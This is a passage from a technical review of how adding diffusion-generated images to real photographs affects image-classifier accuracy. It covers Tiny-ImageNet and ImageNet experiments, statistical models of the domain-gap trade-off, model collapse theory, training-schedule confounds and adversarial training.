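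The team's explanation is that small images contain less information to learn from, so generated images have more opportunity to help. The comparison of networks gives this some support, because both networks that the team tested at two input sizes gained more at the smaller one. ResNet-RS-101 gained 0.78 points at the smaller size and 0.51 at the larger, while DeiT-B gained 1.04 and 0.59.

Another experiment with 64-pixel images had a similar result. Graikos, Yellapragada and Samaras (2023), in *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations*, used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training photographs per class. They fine-tuned a diffusion model trained on unlabeled ImageNet images to generate images of a given class. They then used a small classifier to discard any image whose predicted probability of belonging to the right class was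 below 20%. A ResNet-18 trained only on generated images reached 45.09% accuracy with this filter and about 36% without it, compared with 52.24% when trained on photographs.

The filtered images were added to the full set of 100,000 photographs. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. The columns marked "blended" show results for training that also used Mixup and CutMix, two standard ways of blending training images together.

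| Generated per photograph | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, blended | Wide-ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-50, blended | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-50, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.24 | 52.90 | 53.27 | 56.56 | 53.98 | 57.98 |
| 1 | 56.13 | 58.90 | 58.57 | 62.71 | 59.33 | 64.40 |
| 2 | 58.13 | 62.01 | 61.71 | 66.42 | 62.27 | 66.85 |
| 3 | 59.37 | 62.75 | 62.82 | 66.82 | 63.15 | 67.05 |

The gains are several times larger than on full ImageNet, and they shrink at each step. For the ResNeXt-50 without Mixup and CutMix, the three steps added 5.35, 2.94 and 0.88 points. Increasing to seven generated images per photograph brought still smaller gains. The first step helped more with Mixup and CutMix than without them, whereas on full ImageNet a stronger training recipe seems to have removed the gain.

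These results suggest that adding generated images need not eventually lower accuracy, even when they are worse training data than photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, classifiers trained only on generated images scored 7 points below those trained only on photographs. The gap for Imagen's 256-pixel images was similar, at 8 points, but accuracy with the 256-pixel mixture peaked at one generated image per photograph.

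But the two experiments differ in more than resolution. The Tiny-ImageNet classifiers had fewer than half as many photographs per class, and their generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, so its images could contain information that the 100,000 photographs lacked. Graikos and colleagues also used the same 40-epoch procedure for every classifier. If an epoch covered the whole mixture, the classifiers with three generated images per photograph received four times as many updates as the baseline.

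A bigger weakness of the low-resolution explanation is that it doesn't account for accuracy falling as much as 2.69 points below the baseline. If high-resolution photographs left little to learn from the generated images, accuracy should have flattened near the baseline. The ResNet-50 wasn't close to its limit at 76.39% either, since Yuan and colleagues got 79.6% from the same type of network and the same photographs. Something in the larger generated images must have made the classifier worse, and Azizi and colleagues suggest bias in the generator.

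That bias may be smaller at 64 pixels. Images at that size skip the two enlarging stages, so they cannot contain the errors in fine detail that those stages introduce. Their Fréchet Inception Distance to the training photographs was 1.21, against 1.76 at 256 pixels, though scores at different resolutions are only loosely comparable. In the reconstruction test by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the damage from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was also greatest in fine detail.

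Both explanations are probably partly right. Room for improvement would explain why the 64-pixel curve rises for so long, and cleaner images would explain why it doesn't later fall. If the gap between generated-only and real-only accuracy were much smaller at 64 pixels than at 256, that would suggest cleaner images are the main reason.

### Later results on full ImageNet

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured this curve again with a newer generator. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested many recent generators, but only with training sets made entirely of generated images.

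The closest later measurements on full ImageNet are of individual mixtures. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for 16 epochs on ImageNet plus variants of its photographs, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 made by adding some noise to a photograph and then removing it. One mixture included variants of every photograph. Another included variants only of the photographs that the classifier was slow to learn, about 65% of the total. A third repeated slow-to-learn photographs instead of adding generated images.

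| Added to ImageNet | Amount added | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 67.23% | 73.24% |
| Repeated photographs, slow to learn | 65% | 68.86% | 74.04% |
| Generated variants of all photographs | 100% | 68.95% | 73.72% |
| Generated variants, slow to learn | 65% | 69.28% | 74.77% |

Adding one generated image per photograph again raised accuracy, by 1.72 points for the ResNet-18 and 0.48 for the ResNet-50. But repeating photographs instead helped the ResNet-18 almost as much and the ResNet-50 more. Some of the benefit of a larger training set evidently comes from extra training on difficult examples, or just from more updates. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* includes a similar comparison for small datasets, replacing the generated images with cropped, flipped or otherwise altered photographs and keeping the number of updates the same. The altered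 photographs matched most of the largest gains. Azizi and colleagues made no such comparison, so the 1.2 to 1.8 points that Imagen's images added to a ResNet-50 are best read as an upper estimate of what the images themselves contributed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and a diffusion transformer that they trained from scratch on the same photographs as the classifier. Adding the transformer's images raised accuracy, but each further addition helped less. They also found that it always took more generated images than extra photographs to achieve the same effect.

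In a later study on full ImageNet, *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, Yu et al. (2025) report gains with up to 6 times ImageNet's size in generated images, well past the point where accuracy with the Imagen mixtures began to fall. But they also changed the training method, giving the generated images separate normalisation layers.

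## Why more generated images can first help and then hurt

Accuracy with the Imagen mixtures rose and then fell, although all the generated images came from the same generator and the later ones were presumably no worse. A simple statistical model produces the same rise and fall. In this model, generated images reduce the random error from having too few photographs, but add systematic error because they differ from photographs.

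### Estimating an average from two sources

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, illustrate the trade-off with the task of estimating an average, which is much easier than classification. Suppose d numbers describe each photograph of a tench, and the goal is to estimate the average of each number over all possible tench photographs. Each photograph differs from the true average by random noise, with a variance of 1 in each of the d numbers. Generated images are equally noisy, but they have a different true average. The squared distance between the two true averages is the squared domain gap, B.

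The obvious estimate pools the n photographs with the m generated images and takes the mean. Its expected squared error is

error = (m/(n+m))² × B + d/(n+m)

The term with B is the bias. If a share s of the pool is generated, then, apart from noise, the pooled mean lies a fraction s of the way from the true average of photographs to that of generated images. Its squared distance from the photograph average is therefore s²B. The term with d is the variance, the noise that averaging has not removed. A generated image reduces this noise as much as a photograph does, so the variance depends only on the total number of images.

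With photographs alone, the error is d/n, or V for short. Photographs make up a fraction 1 − s of the pool, so d/(n+m) equals V(1 − s), and the formula becomes

error = s²B + V(1 − s)

The variance falls in proportion to the share of generated images, while the bias grows with the square of that share, so the first few generated images help even when the generator is poor. At a share of 10%, generated images have removed 10% of the variance and added only 1% of B. At 90%, they have added 81% of B, and only 10% of the original variance is left to remove.

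### The turning point and the break-even point

The slope of the error with respect to s is 2sB − V. It is zero at

best share = V/(2B)

and the error there is V − V²/(4B). The mixture does no better than photographs alone once the added bias, s²B, equals the variance removed, sV. That happens at

break-even share = V/B

which is exactly twice the best share. The number of images more than doubles between these points, because each further increase in the share takes more images than the last. The turning point comes at V/(2B − V) generated images per photograph and the break-even point at V/(B − V).

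Both formulas can give shares above 100%, which no mixture can reach. In that case the corresponding point doesn't exist.

| Squared domain gap | Pooled error as generated images increase |
|---|---|
| B = 0 | Falls towards zero, as if the images were photographs |
| B up to V/2 | Falls throughout, towards B |
| B between V/2 and V | Falls, then rises, but stays below V |
| B above V | Falls, then rises above V |

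In the model, training on n generated images gives an error of B + V, which is always higher than the error of V from training on n photographs. But if B is less than half of V, adding generated images to the photographs never increases the error. This may explain why accuracy kept rising on Tiny-ImageNet, where V was probably large because the dataset is small.

The model may also explain why better-trained networks gained so little from Imagen's images. A better training recipe acts much like a smaller V, and the largest possible gain from pooling is V²/(4B). If B stays the same, halving V cuts that gain to a quarter and halves the fraction of the error that the generated images remove. However, B may also differ between networks.

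Doubling the number of real photographs slightly lowers the best number of generated images to add. That number is d/(2B − V), and V shrinks as photographs are added, so it falls towards d/(2B).

### Giving generated images less weight

Pooling ties the number of generated images to their influence. With nine per photograph, they supply 90% of the mean, whether or not they deserve it. Jain and colleagues separate the two by averaging each source on its own and then combining the averages with a weight α:

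estimate = (1 − α) × average of photographs + α × average of generated images

error = α²B + α²d/m + (1 − α)²V

For a given α, generating more images now reduces the noise in the generated average (the term α²d/m) but doesn't change the bias. With unlimited generated images, that noise is zero, the best weight is V/(B + V), and the error at that weight is BV/(B + V).

The table shows an example with V = 1 and B = 1.3. This value of B puts the break-even point at 3.3 generated images per photograph, close to the break-even point for the 256-pixel Imagen mixture.

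| Generated per photograph | Share, s | Bias | Variance | Pooled error | Best weight, α | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.625 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3.33 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
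| 9 | 90% | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Pooling reaches its lowest error, 0.81, at a share of about 0.38. Optimal weighting reaches an error of 0.57 with unlimited generated images, and it beats pooling's lowest error with only one generated image per photograph. Its error never rises as more are added. In this model, then, accuracy falls because pooling gives the generated images more total weight as their number grows, and the images themselves need not be harmful.

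### Stein's paradox

For any number of generated images, the error with the best weight is

weighted error = V × (B + d/m)/(B + d/m + V)

The fraction is below 1 for every value of B, so optimally weighted generated images always reduce the error, even if they look nothing like photographs. Jain and colleagues trace this odd result to Stein's paradox, which the statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s. When three or more averages are estimated at once, pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount lowers their expected total squared error.

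The reason is that noise tends to push an estimate away from any fixed point. If the squared distance from the point to the true average is B, the expected squared distance to the average of n photographs is B + V, where V is the variance of that second average. Moving the estimate slightly back towards the point therefore corrects some of the noise on average. This works for any fixed point, even the average of a set of bad generated images.

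Jain and colleagues showed this in a simulated linear regression with 500 coefficients. They made the coefficients behind the second data source perpendicular to the real ones, so that the source contained no useful information about them. A weighted mixture of the two sources still gave a lower error than real data alone. They describe the extra data as a regulariser, meaning that it restrains the fit. A small gain from generated images is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything from them about a class such as tench, since an ordinary penalty on large weights might have produced the same gain.

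The guaranteed improvement is also small when the gap is large. With V = 1 and B = 20, the best weight is 0.05, which reduces the error by 5%, and any weight above about 0.1 gives a larger error than a weight of 0.

The best weight depends on B, which is unknown. In the averaging problem, we can estimate B from the data, because the squared distance between the average photograph and the average of very many generated images is about B + V. Stein's analysis implies that a weight chosen from the data can preserve the advantage when d is at least 3. For other models, Jain and colleagues recommend training with several weights and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out real data. The weight need not be precise when the gap is moderate. In the example with B = 1.3 and unlimited generated images, every weight up to 0.87 gives a lower error than photographs alone, and weights of 0.3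 and 0.6 give errors of 0.61 and 0.63, close to the optimal 0.57.

### The trade-off in more complex models

*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar trade-off for a much wider class of models. It assumes an unlimited supply of generated data and minimises a loss that gives weight 1 − λ to the real examples and λ to the generated ones. One part of its upper bound on the test error grows with λ and with the distance between the real and generated distributions. Another part generally shrinks as λ grows, because the generated data make the result less sensitive to any single real example. If the distance is zero, the best λ is 1, which means generating as much as possible. Otherwise, the bound first falls and then rises as λ grows.

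For kernel regression, a flexible method of fitting curves, the estimated best number of generated examples grows roughly as n to a power between 0.75 and 0.78, where n is the number of real examples. With ten times as many real examples, the best number of generated ones is about six times as large. In the averaging model the best number hardly changes, but in both cases the best ratio of generated to real data falls as the real set grows. The exponent comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, which may not have its minimum where the true error does.

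Their experiments test the role of the domain gap more directly than any of the ImageNet results. They trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 brain scans (about 4,500 image slices) and added between 0.25 and 8 generated slices per real one. Validation loss fell and then rose, with the minimum at about two generated slices per real one, whereas adding real scans kept lowering it. They then widened the gap by taking images from the diffusion model before it had removed all the noise. With noisier images, the U-shaped loss curve became sharper and the best ratio of generated to real slices fell. In a test with 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, accuracy kept improving as they added fully denoised images, but levelled off or declined with noisier ones.

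The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. For the brain scans, Shidani and colleagues' formula gave a best ratio of 1.96 with raw pixel values, close to the observed 2. After they rescaled the pixels to unit variance, it gave 0.12. Rescaling doesn't change what the images show, so the match at 1.96 may be luck.

### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) use much the same mathematics to reach the more pessimistic conclusion that even one generated example per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving a model. "Model collapse" usually refers to generators that deteriorate when they train on the output of earlier generators, but they use the term for a case that needs only one round of training on a mixture of real and generated data.

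They analyse linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input features. Real and generated inputs follow the same distribution, but a different rule produces the labels. The generated pictures would be perfect, so to speak, and the labels slightly wrong. The difference between the two rules is random and unrelated to the true rule. In the simplest case, c² is the average squared difference between the labels that the two rules give to the same input. Dohmatob and colleagues then let the training set grow while the generated share stays fixed. For training sets much larger than d, with label noise of variance σ², the error is approximately

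error = σ²d/(n+m) + s²c²

This is the pooled-error formula with σ² = 1 and c² in place of B. The conclusions differ because Jain and colleagues keep the number of photographs fixed and add generated images, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues increase both in proportion. When both increase, the variance shrinks towards zero but the bias stays at s²c², which is the error floor for that share. Training on real data alone has no such floor in this setting.

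The break-even share, V/B, also explains the result. As photographs accumulate, V shrinks, so the break-even share shrinks too and eventually falls below any fixed share.

How soon the generated images start to hurt depends heavily on their share of the training set. In the example with V = 1 and B = 1.3, a half-generated training set becomes worse than its photographs alone once the number of photographs grows to 1.5 times its original size. With a generated share of one in a thousand, the number must grow to about 770 times its original size. If the example described ImageNet, that would be nearly a billion photographs, and the floor would be about a millionth of B. The theorem holds for tiny shares, but with realistic amounts of data their harm would be too small to measure unless the generated data were extremely poor.

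Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments with neural networks support the general pattern. In small networks that classified handwritten digits, the harm disappeared only as the generated share approached zero. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a mix of original children's stories and stories generated by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional data. They predict that this improvement will eventually stop, or at least become much slower, but they did not observe this in the mixtures.

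The theory also predicts that poor generated data do more harm to larger models, up to roughly the size at which a model can fit its training set exactly. Beyond that size, making the model larger can reduce the harm but not remove it. The analysis applies to networks with a fixed random first layer, so its implications for an ImageNet classifier with all layers trained are uncertain.

### Ways around the error floor

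Dohmatob and colleagues state that weighting the data, as Jain and colleagues propose, cannot generally prevent strong collapse. This is true if the weight on generated images stays fixed as the data grow, but not if the best weight is used for each amount of data. The weight can always be set to zero, which means training on real data alone, and the error then has no floor. In the averaging model, the best weight shrinks towards zero as photographs accumulate, and the error shrinks with it.

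The two groups therefore disagree less than their wording suggests. When real data is abundant, generated images must have almost no influence on training, through either a small share of the data or a small weight. Weighting prevents the harm, but the benefit also shrinks. When V is a hundredth of B, optimally weighted generated images reduce the error by only about 1%. Weighting also requires knowing which images are generated, and someone who collects pictures from the web may not know.

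Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a different mixing method in detail, in which a model repeatedly relabels the generated examples and trains again. In their tests with equal amounts of real and generated data, the method restored the normal rate of improvement but did worse than discarding the generated half.

Other theorists have calculated the best weights for repeated rounds of training, where each model learns from fresh real data and its predecessor's output. In some settings, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) and *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) both derive a best weight on real data of about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This figure shouldn't be used as a rule for classifiers, because a classifier trains once on images from a fixed generator and its best weight depends on V and B.

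Changing the order of training may also help. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses models that see each example once. Training on a mixture of real and generated data leaves an error floor, a level below which the error can't fall, but a simple two-stage procedure avoids it. The proof covers only linear regression, but it traces the problem to how the model uses the generated data.

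Filtering can reduce the gap itself. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that training on ever more synthesised data requires verification, a check that separates good examples from bad ones. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends the theory to filters that also judge how difficult an example is. In the averaging model, if a filter halved the gap B from 1.3 to 0.65, the turning point would move from 0.6 to 3.3 generated images per photograph, the best pooled error would fall from 0.81 to 0.62, and there would be no break-even point. But a filter cannot restore kinds of picture that the generator never makes, so some of the gap would probably remain after any amount of filtering.

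Another reply is that collapse is avoidable as long as people keep their real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They point to proofs that the error grows without limit if each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, but stays bounded if generated data accumulate alongside the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, collapse is avoidable even as the real share shrinks towards zero, though it also gives cases where models collapse arbitrarily quickly. These results are evidence against endless degradation, but they don't refute Dohmatob and colleagues, because an error can stay bounded and still stop improving. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that generated data may change scaling laws.

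The evidence from large language models is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on partly synthetic text need not degrade performance and can substantially improve it with the right kind of text and mixing ratio. However, training on textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of collapse. We would expect this variation if the domain gap differs between kinds of text.

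### Where classifiers depart from the model

The averaging model measures squared error, but top-1 accuracy depends only on which class ranks first. If generated images lower a classifier's probability for "tench" from 0.9 to 0.7 on a photo of a tench, the loss rises but the answer stays the same. Bias can therefore build up without affecting accuracy, then reduce it sharply once many images are close to being misclassified. As generated images are added, loss and accuracy may therefore start to worsen at different points. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly cover classification error, but in their simulations with two classes, the two kinds of error responded similarly to the weight.

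B also depends on the prompts, the guidance scale and the features that the classifier uses, not only on the generator. The model is especially poor at accounting for variety. Estimating an average requires only the centre of the data, so under the model a generator that produced the same average tench every time would be ideal, even though a classifier trained on that one picture would be useless. For classifiers, B has to include what is missing from the generated images as well as what is wrong with them.

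The formula also assumes that the generator's errors are unrelated to the particular photographs in the training set. This assumption fails when a team fine-tunes the generator on those photographs, as Azizi and colleagues did. In the extreme case, the generator has only memorised the photographs, and its images centre on their average instead of the true average. The squared gap between these two averages is V on average, so the formula predicts that adding one generated image per photograph will reduce the error by a quarter. The error doesn't actually fall, because the generated images have the same noise as the photographs. The formula is therefore likely to overestimate the gains from a fine-tuned generator, unless that generator also learned from a large outside collection, as Imagen did.

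A deep network can also learn to tell generated images from photographs. The averaging model fits a single answer to both, so the generated images bias its answer for photographs. A network with millions of weights may recognize generated images by their fine detail and apply partly separate rules to them. The bias would then be smaller than s²B, but so would the benefit, because less of what the network learned from generated images would carry over to photographs.

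Finally, the averaging model computes the mean of all its data in one step, however many images there are. A classifier learns gradually from a limited number of samples, and if that number stays fixed, each use of a generated image leaves one fewer use of a photograph.

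## Training length and how often each image is seen

Two counts show how a training run divides its samples between photographs and generated images. With S samples seen and a batch share of q,

passes per photograph = S(1 − q)/n

passes per generated image = Sq/m

Multiplying each count by its number of images and adding the results gives S again. So when the synthetic budget m grows, at least one of these has to change: the passes per photograph, the passes per generated image or the total amount of training.

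The table starts from ImageNet with one generated image per photograph and shows three ways to go up to nine.

| Training set and schedule | Samples seen, S | Batch share, q | Passes per photograph | Passes per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per photograph | 115 million | 50% | 45 | 45 |
| Nine, same S, batches drawn from the whole pool | 115 million | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Nine, same S, same batch share | 115 million | 50% | 45 | 5 |
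| Nine, 45 epochs on the enlarged set | 576 million | 90% | 45 | 45 |

The classifier in the second row sees each photograph a fifth as often as before, and the one in the last row trains five times as long. Yet a paper could describe any of the last three rows as the same training recipe with more generated images.

### The 130 epochs in the Imagen experiment

Azizi and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 for 130 epochs at a batch size of 4,096. If an epoch is a pass through the merged set, adding generated images makes training longer. If the number of steps is instead fixed at the number used for photographs alone, the classifier sees each photograph less often as generated images are added. The table counts ImageNet as 1.2 million images, as Azizi and colleagues do.

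| Total images | Samples seen, epochs on merged set | Passes per photograph | Samples seen, fixed steps | Passes per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 156 million | 130 | 156 million | 130 |
| 2.4 million | 312 million | 130 | 156 million | 65 |
| 4.8 million | 624 million | 130 | 156 million | 33 |
| 12 million | 1.56 billion | 130 | 156 million | 13 |

The paper doesn't specify which is right. Its appendix lists one number of epochs per network, with no separate number for mixtures. It also says all classifiers were trained "until convergence", and the introduction lists longer training as one of the things that improved accuracy. Training software normally counts an epoch as one pass through the loaded dataset. Together, these details weakly suggest that the epochs were counted on the merged set.

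If each epoch was a pass over the merged set, the fall in accuracy is strong evidence that the generated images caused it. The classifier trained on 12 million images saw every photograph as often as the baseline did and received ten times as many weight updates, about 380,000 instead of 38,000, but was less accurate. The initial rise is then harder to interpret, because the classifier with the best mixture was trained for twice as many steps as the baseline. The missing control is a classifier trained on photographs alone for the same number of steps, which would be 260 epochs for the best mixture.

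With a fixed number of training steps, the baseline already is that control, and the rise is more impressive because accuracy improved even though the classifier saw each photograph only half as often. The fall could then come from seeing each photograph fewer times rather than from any harm done by the generated images. With nine generated images per photograph, the classifier saw each photograph 13 times and reached 75.04% or 73.70%, depending on the resolution of the generated images. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* reports 73.24% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs alone for 16 epochs. The recipes differ, but a classifier that saw each photograph 13 times and learned almost nothing from the generated images might score in the same range. Training on photographs alone for 13 epochs would test this.

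The schedule can't explain all the results under either interpretation. The 256-pixel and 1024-pixel mixtures contained the same numbers of images, so they presumably had the same schedule. Yet at 12 million images, accuracy differed by 1.34 points between them, and accuracy with 64-pixel images was still rising. Those differences must come from the images or from how much training each resolution needs.

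Results on photographs alone give some idea of how much the missing control might have gained. The stronger recipe that Azizi and colleagues used for their ResNet-50 beat the CAS recipe by 3.3 points, nearly twice the largest gain from generated images. Extra updates can't be the reason, because the stronger recipe made only about 38,000, compared with 105,000. But its batch was four times as large, so the classifier saw more samples. Its other changes included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which stops the network from becoming fully certain of a label. Yuan and colleagues' recipe added another 3.2 points.

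Neither comparison changes training length alone, so the result of a 260-epoch control is hard to guess. But both show that changes to training can easily produce a gain of one or two points without any new images.

### Repeated images and fresh ones

The two interpretations would matter less if a new image were about as useful as a repeated one. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi tested this with generated images in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020). They sampled 6 million images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. They labelled the generated images with another network that was 98.5% accurate on CIFAR-10.

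They then trained pairs of identical classifiers for the same number of steps. One classifier in each pair saw 50,000 of the images 100 times each, and the other saw 5 million images once each. They tested both on further images from the same generator, so no domain gap affected the comparison. They measured soft error, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

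Having 100 times as many distinct images made little difference. The two soft errors were close for networks ranging from simple fully connected ones to modern convolutional ones. For 500 randomly chosen designs, they were often within 3 points of each other. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a classifier to tell hunting dogs from birds in ImageNet photographs, comparing 10,000 photographs shown 120 times each with 155,000 shown fewer than eight times each.

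The finding holds only until the classifier has nearly memorised the smaller set. Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each comparison when training error fell below 1%. After that point, a classifier trained on repeated images hardly improves, while one trained on fresh images keeps improving. A larger training set therefore helps mainly by delaying this point, so longer training remains useful. The gap between the two classifiers was larger for small training sets and when the images were not randomly altered during training.

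A ResNet-50 trained on heavily augmented photographs of 1,000 classes probably doesn't get close to 1% training error in 130 epochs. If so, adding photographs without adding training steps would have helped little, and adding imperfect generated images would have helped even less. This makes it more likely that longer training contributed to the Imagen gain, provided that each epoch covered both the real and the generated images.

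In these experiments, training on repeated images and training on fresh ones gave very different test losses, even where the soft error stayed close. Classifiers trained many times on the same images become overconfident, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Repetition can therefore change a scaling law fitted to loss even when it has little effect on accuracy.

### The schedule behind the bend at 4 million images

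Fan and colleagues trained for longer on larger generated sets. At a batch size of 4,096, they trained for 95,000 steps on 1 million images, 190,000 on 2 million and 285,000 on 4 million, so each doubling added 95,000 steps. The table assumes this pattern continued above 4 million images. The pattern can't hold for much smaller sets, since it would give zero steps at 500,000 images.

| Generated images | Steps | Samples seen | Passes per image |
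|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95,000 | 389 million | 389 |
| 2 million | 190,000 | 778 million | 389 |
| 4 million | 285,000 | 1.17 billion | 292 |
| 8 million | 380,000 | 1.56 billion | 195 |
| 16 million | 475,000 | 1.95 billion | 122 |
| 64 million | 665,000 | 2.72 billion | 43 |

Forty-three passes is still a lot, so the drop in passes probably doesn't matter in itself, but the slow growth in total training may. As the number of images grew 16-fold, from 4 million to 64 million, the number of samples seen in training grew only 2.3-fold. If accuracy depends more on samples seen than on the number of distinct images, as it did in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the curve should bend about where it did.

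Fitting two power laws to the same pair of results, one using the number of images and the other the number of samples, gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. For Stable Diffusion with caption prompts, the error on ImageNet-V2 fell from 54.7% at 1 million images to 47.3% at 4 million.

| Generated images | Measured accuracy | Predicted from images | Predicted from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
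| 8 million | 54.2% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| 16 million | 54.8% | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| 64 million | 55.0% | 64.6% | 57.7% |

The prediction from samples is almost right at 8 million images and less than 3 points too high at 64 million, so the training schedule could account for most of the bend. This is only a possibility, because the power law is based on just two data points and because images and samples grew together up to 4 million, so their effects can't be separated in the early part of the curve.

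The experiments with CLIP fit this explanation. Fan and colleagues trained the CLIP models for 32 epochs at every dataset size, so the number of samples seen grew in proportion to the number of images, and the power law held for much longer. But CLIP learns a different task, so the comparison is loose. The result with the larger ViT-L also fits, since a larger network often learns more from each sample.

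Training length can't explain why accuracy was so low with generated images. With identical training settings, 1 million photographs gave 66.7% accuracy after 389 million samples, whereas 64 million generated images gave 55.0% after seven times as many samples. The nearly flat curve for class-name prompts at high guidance is further evidence, because it flattened just where the schedule was adding training fastest.

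A simple test would be to train on 4 million of the generated images for 665,000 steps. If accuracy rose to about 55%, that would mean the other 60 million images had contributed almost nothing.

### Varying budget and length separately

Research on adversarial training comes closest to separating the two factors. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a classifier to misclassify it. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training images so that the classifier learns to resist them. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier still gets right after such changes, which are usually generated by a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

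In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model trained only on those photographs. They defined an epoch as 50,000 samples regardless of how many generated images were available, and kept the share of generated images in each batch fixed at 70% or 80%. Adding more generated images therefore changed neither the amount of training nor how often each photograph was seen.

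One experiment varied the training budget and trained for 400 epochs, or 20 million samples. The table gives robust accuracy at the end of training and at the best point during it.

| Generated images | Passes per generated image | Robust accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45.29% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 48.85% | 55.71% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.11% | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.77% | 62.76% |
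| 1 million | 14 | 63.50% | 63.35% |
| 5 million | about 3 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | about 0.3 | 64.51% | 64.53% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked early and then fell by 9 points as the classifier overfitted. Adding half a million generated images prevented this drop, and adding more helped little. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a network too small to use all the data, much as Fan and colleagues did for their own curve. But a 400-epoch run draws only 14 to 16 million generated images, so a classifier with 50 million available is never trained on most of them. Enlarging the set beyond about 15 million could therefore hardly have made a difference, whatever the size of the network.

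In a second experiment, they kept the budget at 20 million images and varied the length.

| Epochs | Passes per photograph | Passes per generated image | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 0.8 | 63.84% |
| 800 | 160 | 1.6 | 65.63% |
| 1,600 | 320 | 3.2 | 67.10% |
| 2,400 | 480 | 4.8 | 67.30% |

Six times as much training raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points, while using 50 million images instead of 1 million in the 400-epoch runs added only 1 point. Longer training helped only because there were enough images. With photographs alone, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. The same doubling, along with a larger batch, added about 0.6 points with 1 million generated images and 1.8 points with 20 million. This is consistent with the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, which suggests that new images help by making more training possible.

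Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, continued to much larger budgets. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, showing almost every image exactly once. They fitted the loss with

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of images. E is an error floor, and both B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The floor was 0.56 for one of their best generators and an estimated 0.48 for a perfect one. Each doubling of D removes about 15% of the middle term. Because the classifiers saw each image once, D is also the number of samples seen, so the law can't say what more images would do without more training, or more training without more images.

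Their best classifier reached 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the best one by Wang and colleagues. Their classifier saw 500 million samples during training, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the 50,000 photographs. One sample in eight was a photograph, so it saw each photograph more than a thousand times but each generated image only once or twice. Another classifier saw 300 million generated images once each and no photographs, and reached 71.7%.

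These results don't carry over directly to ordinary classifiers on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the Imagen mixtures also continued to improve at low resolution. Adversarial training overfits much faster than ordinary training, so extra images have more overfitting to reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images at about 100%, which leaves little room for improvement there. The experimental design of Wang and colleagues does carry over, with its fixed-size epochs and fixed share of generated images in each batch.

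More recent work has extended adversarial training with generated images to full ImageNet. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained two networks for 100 epochs, with and without 4 million generated images, about three for each real photograph.

| Network | Generated images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
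| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% |
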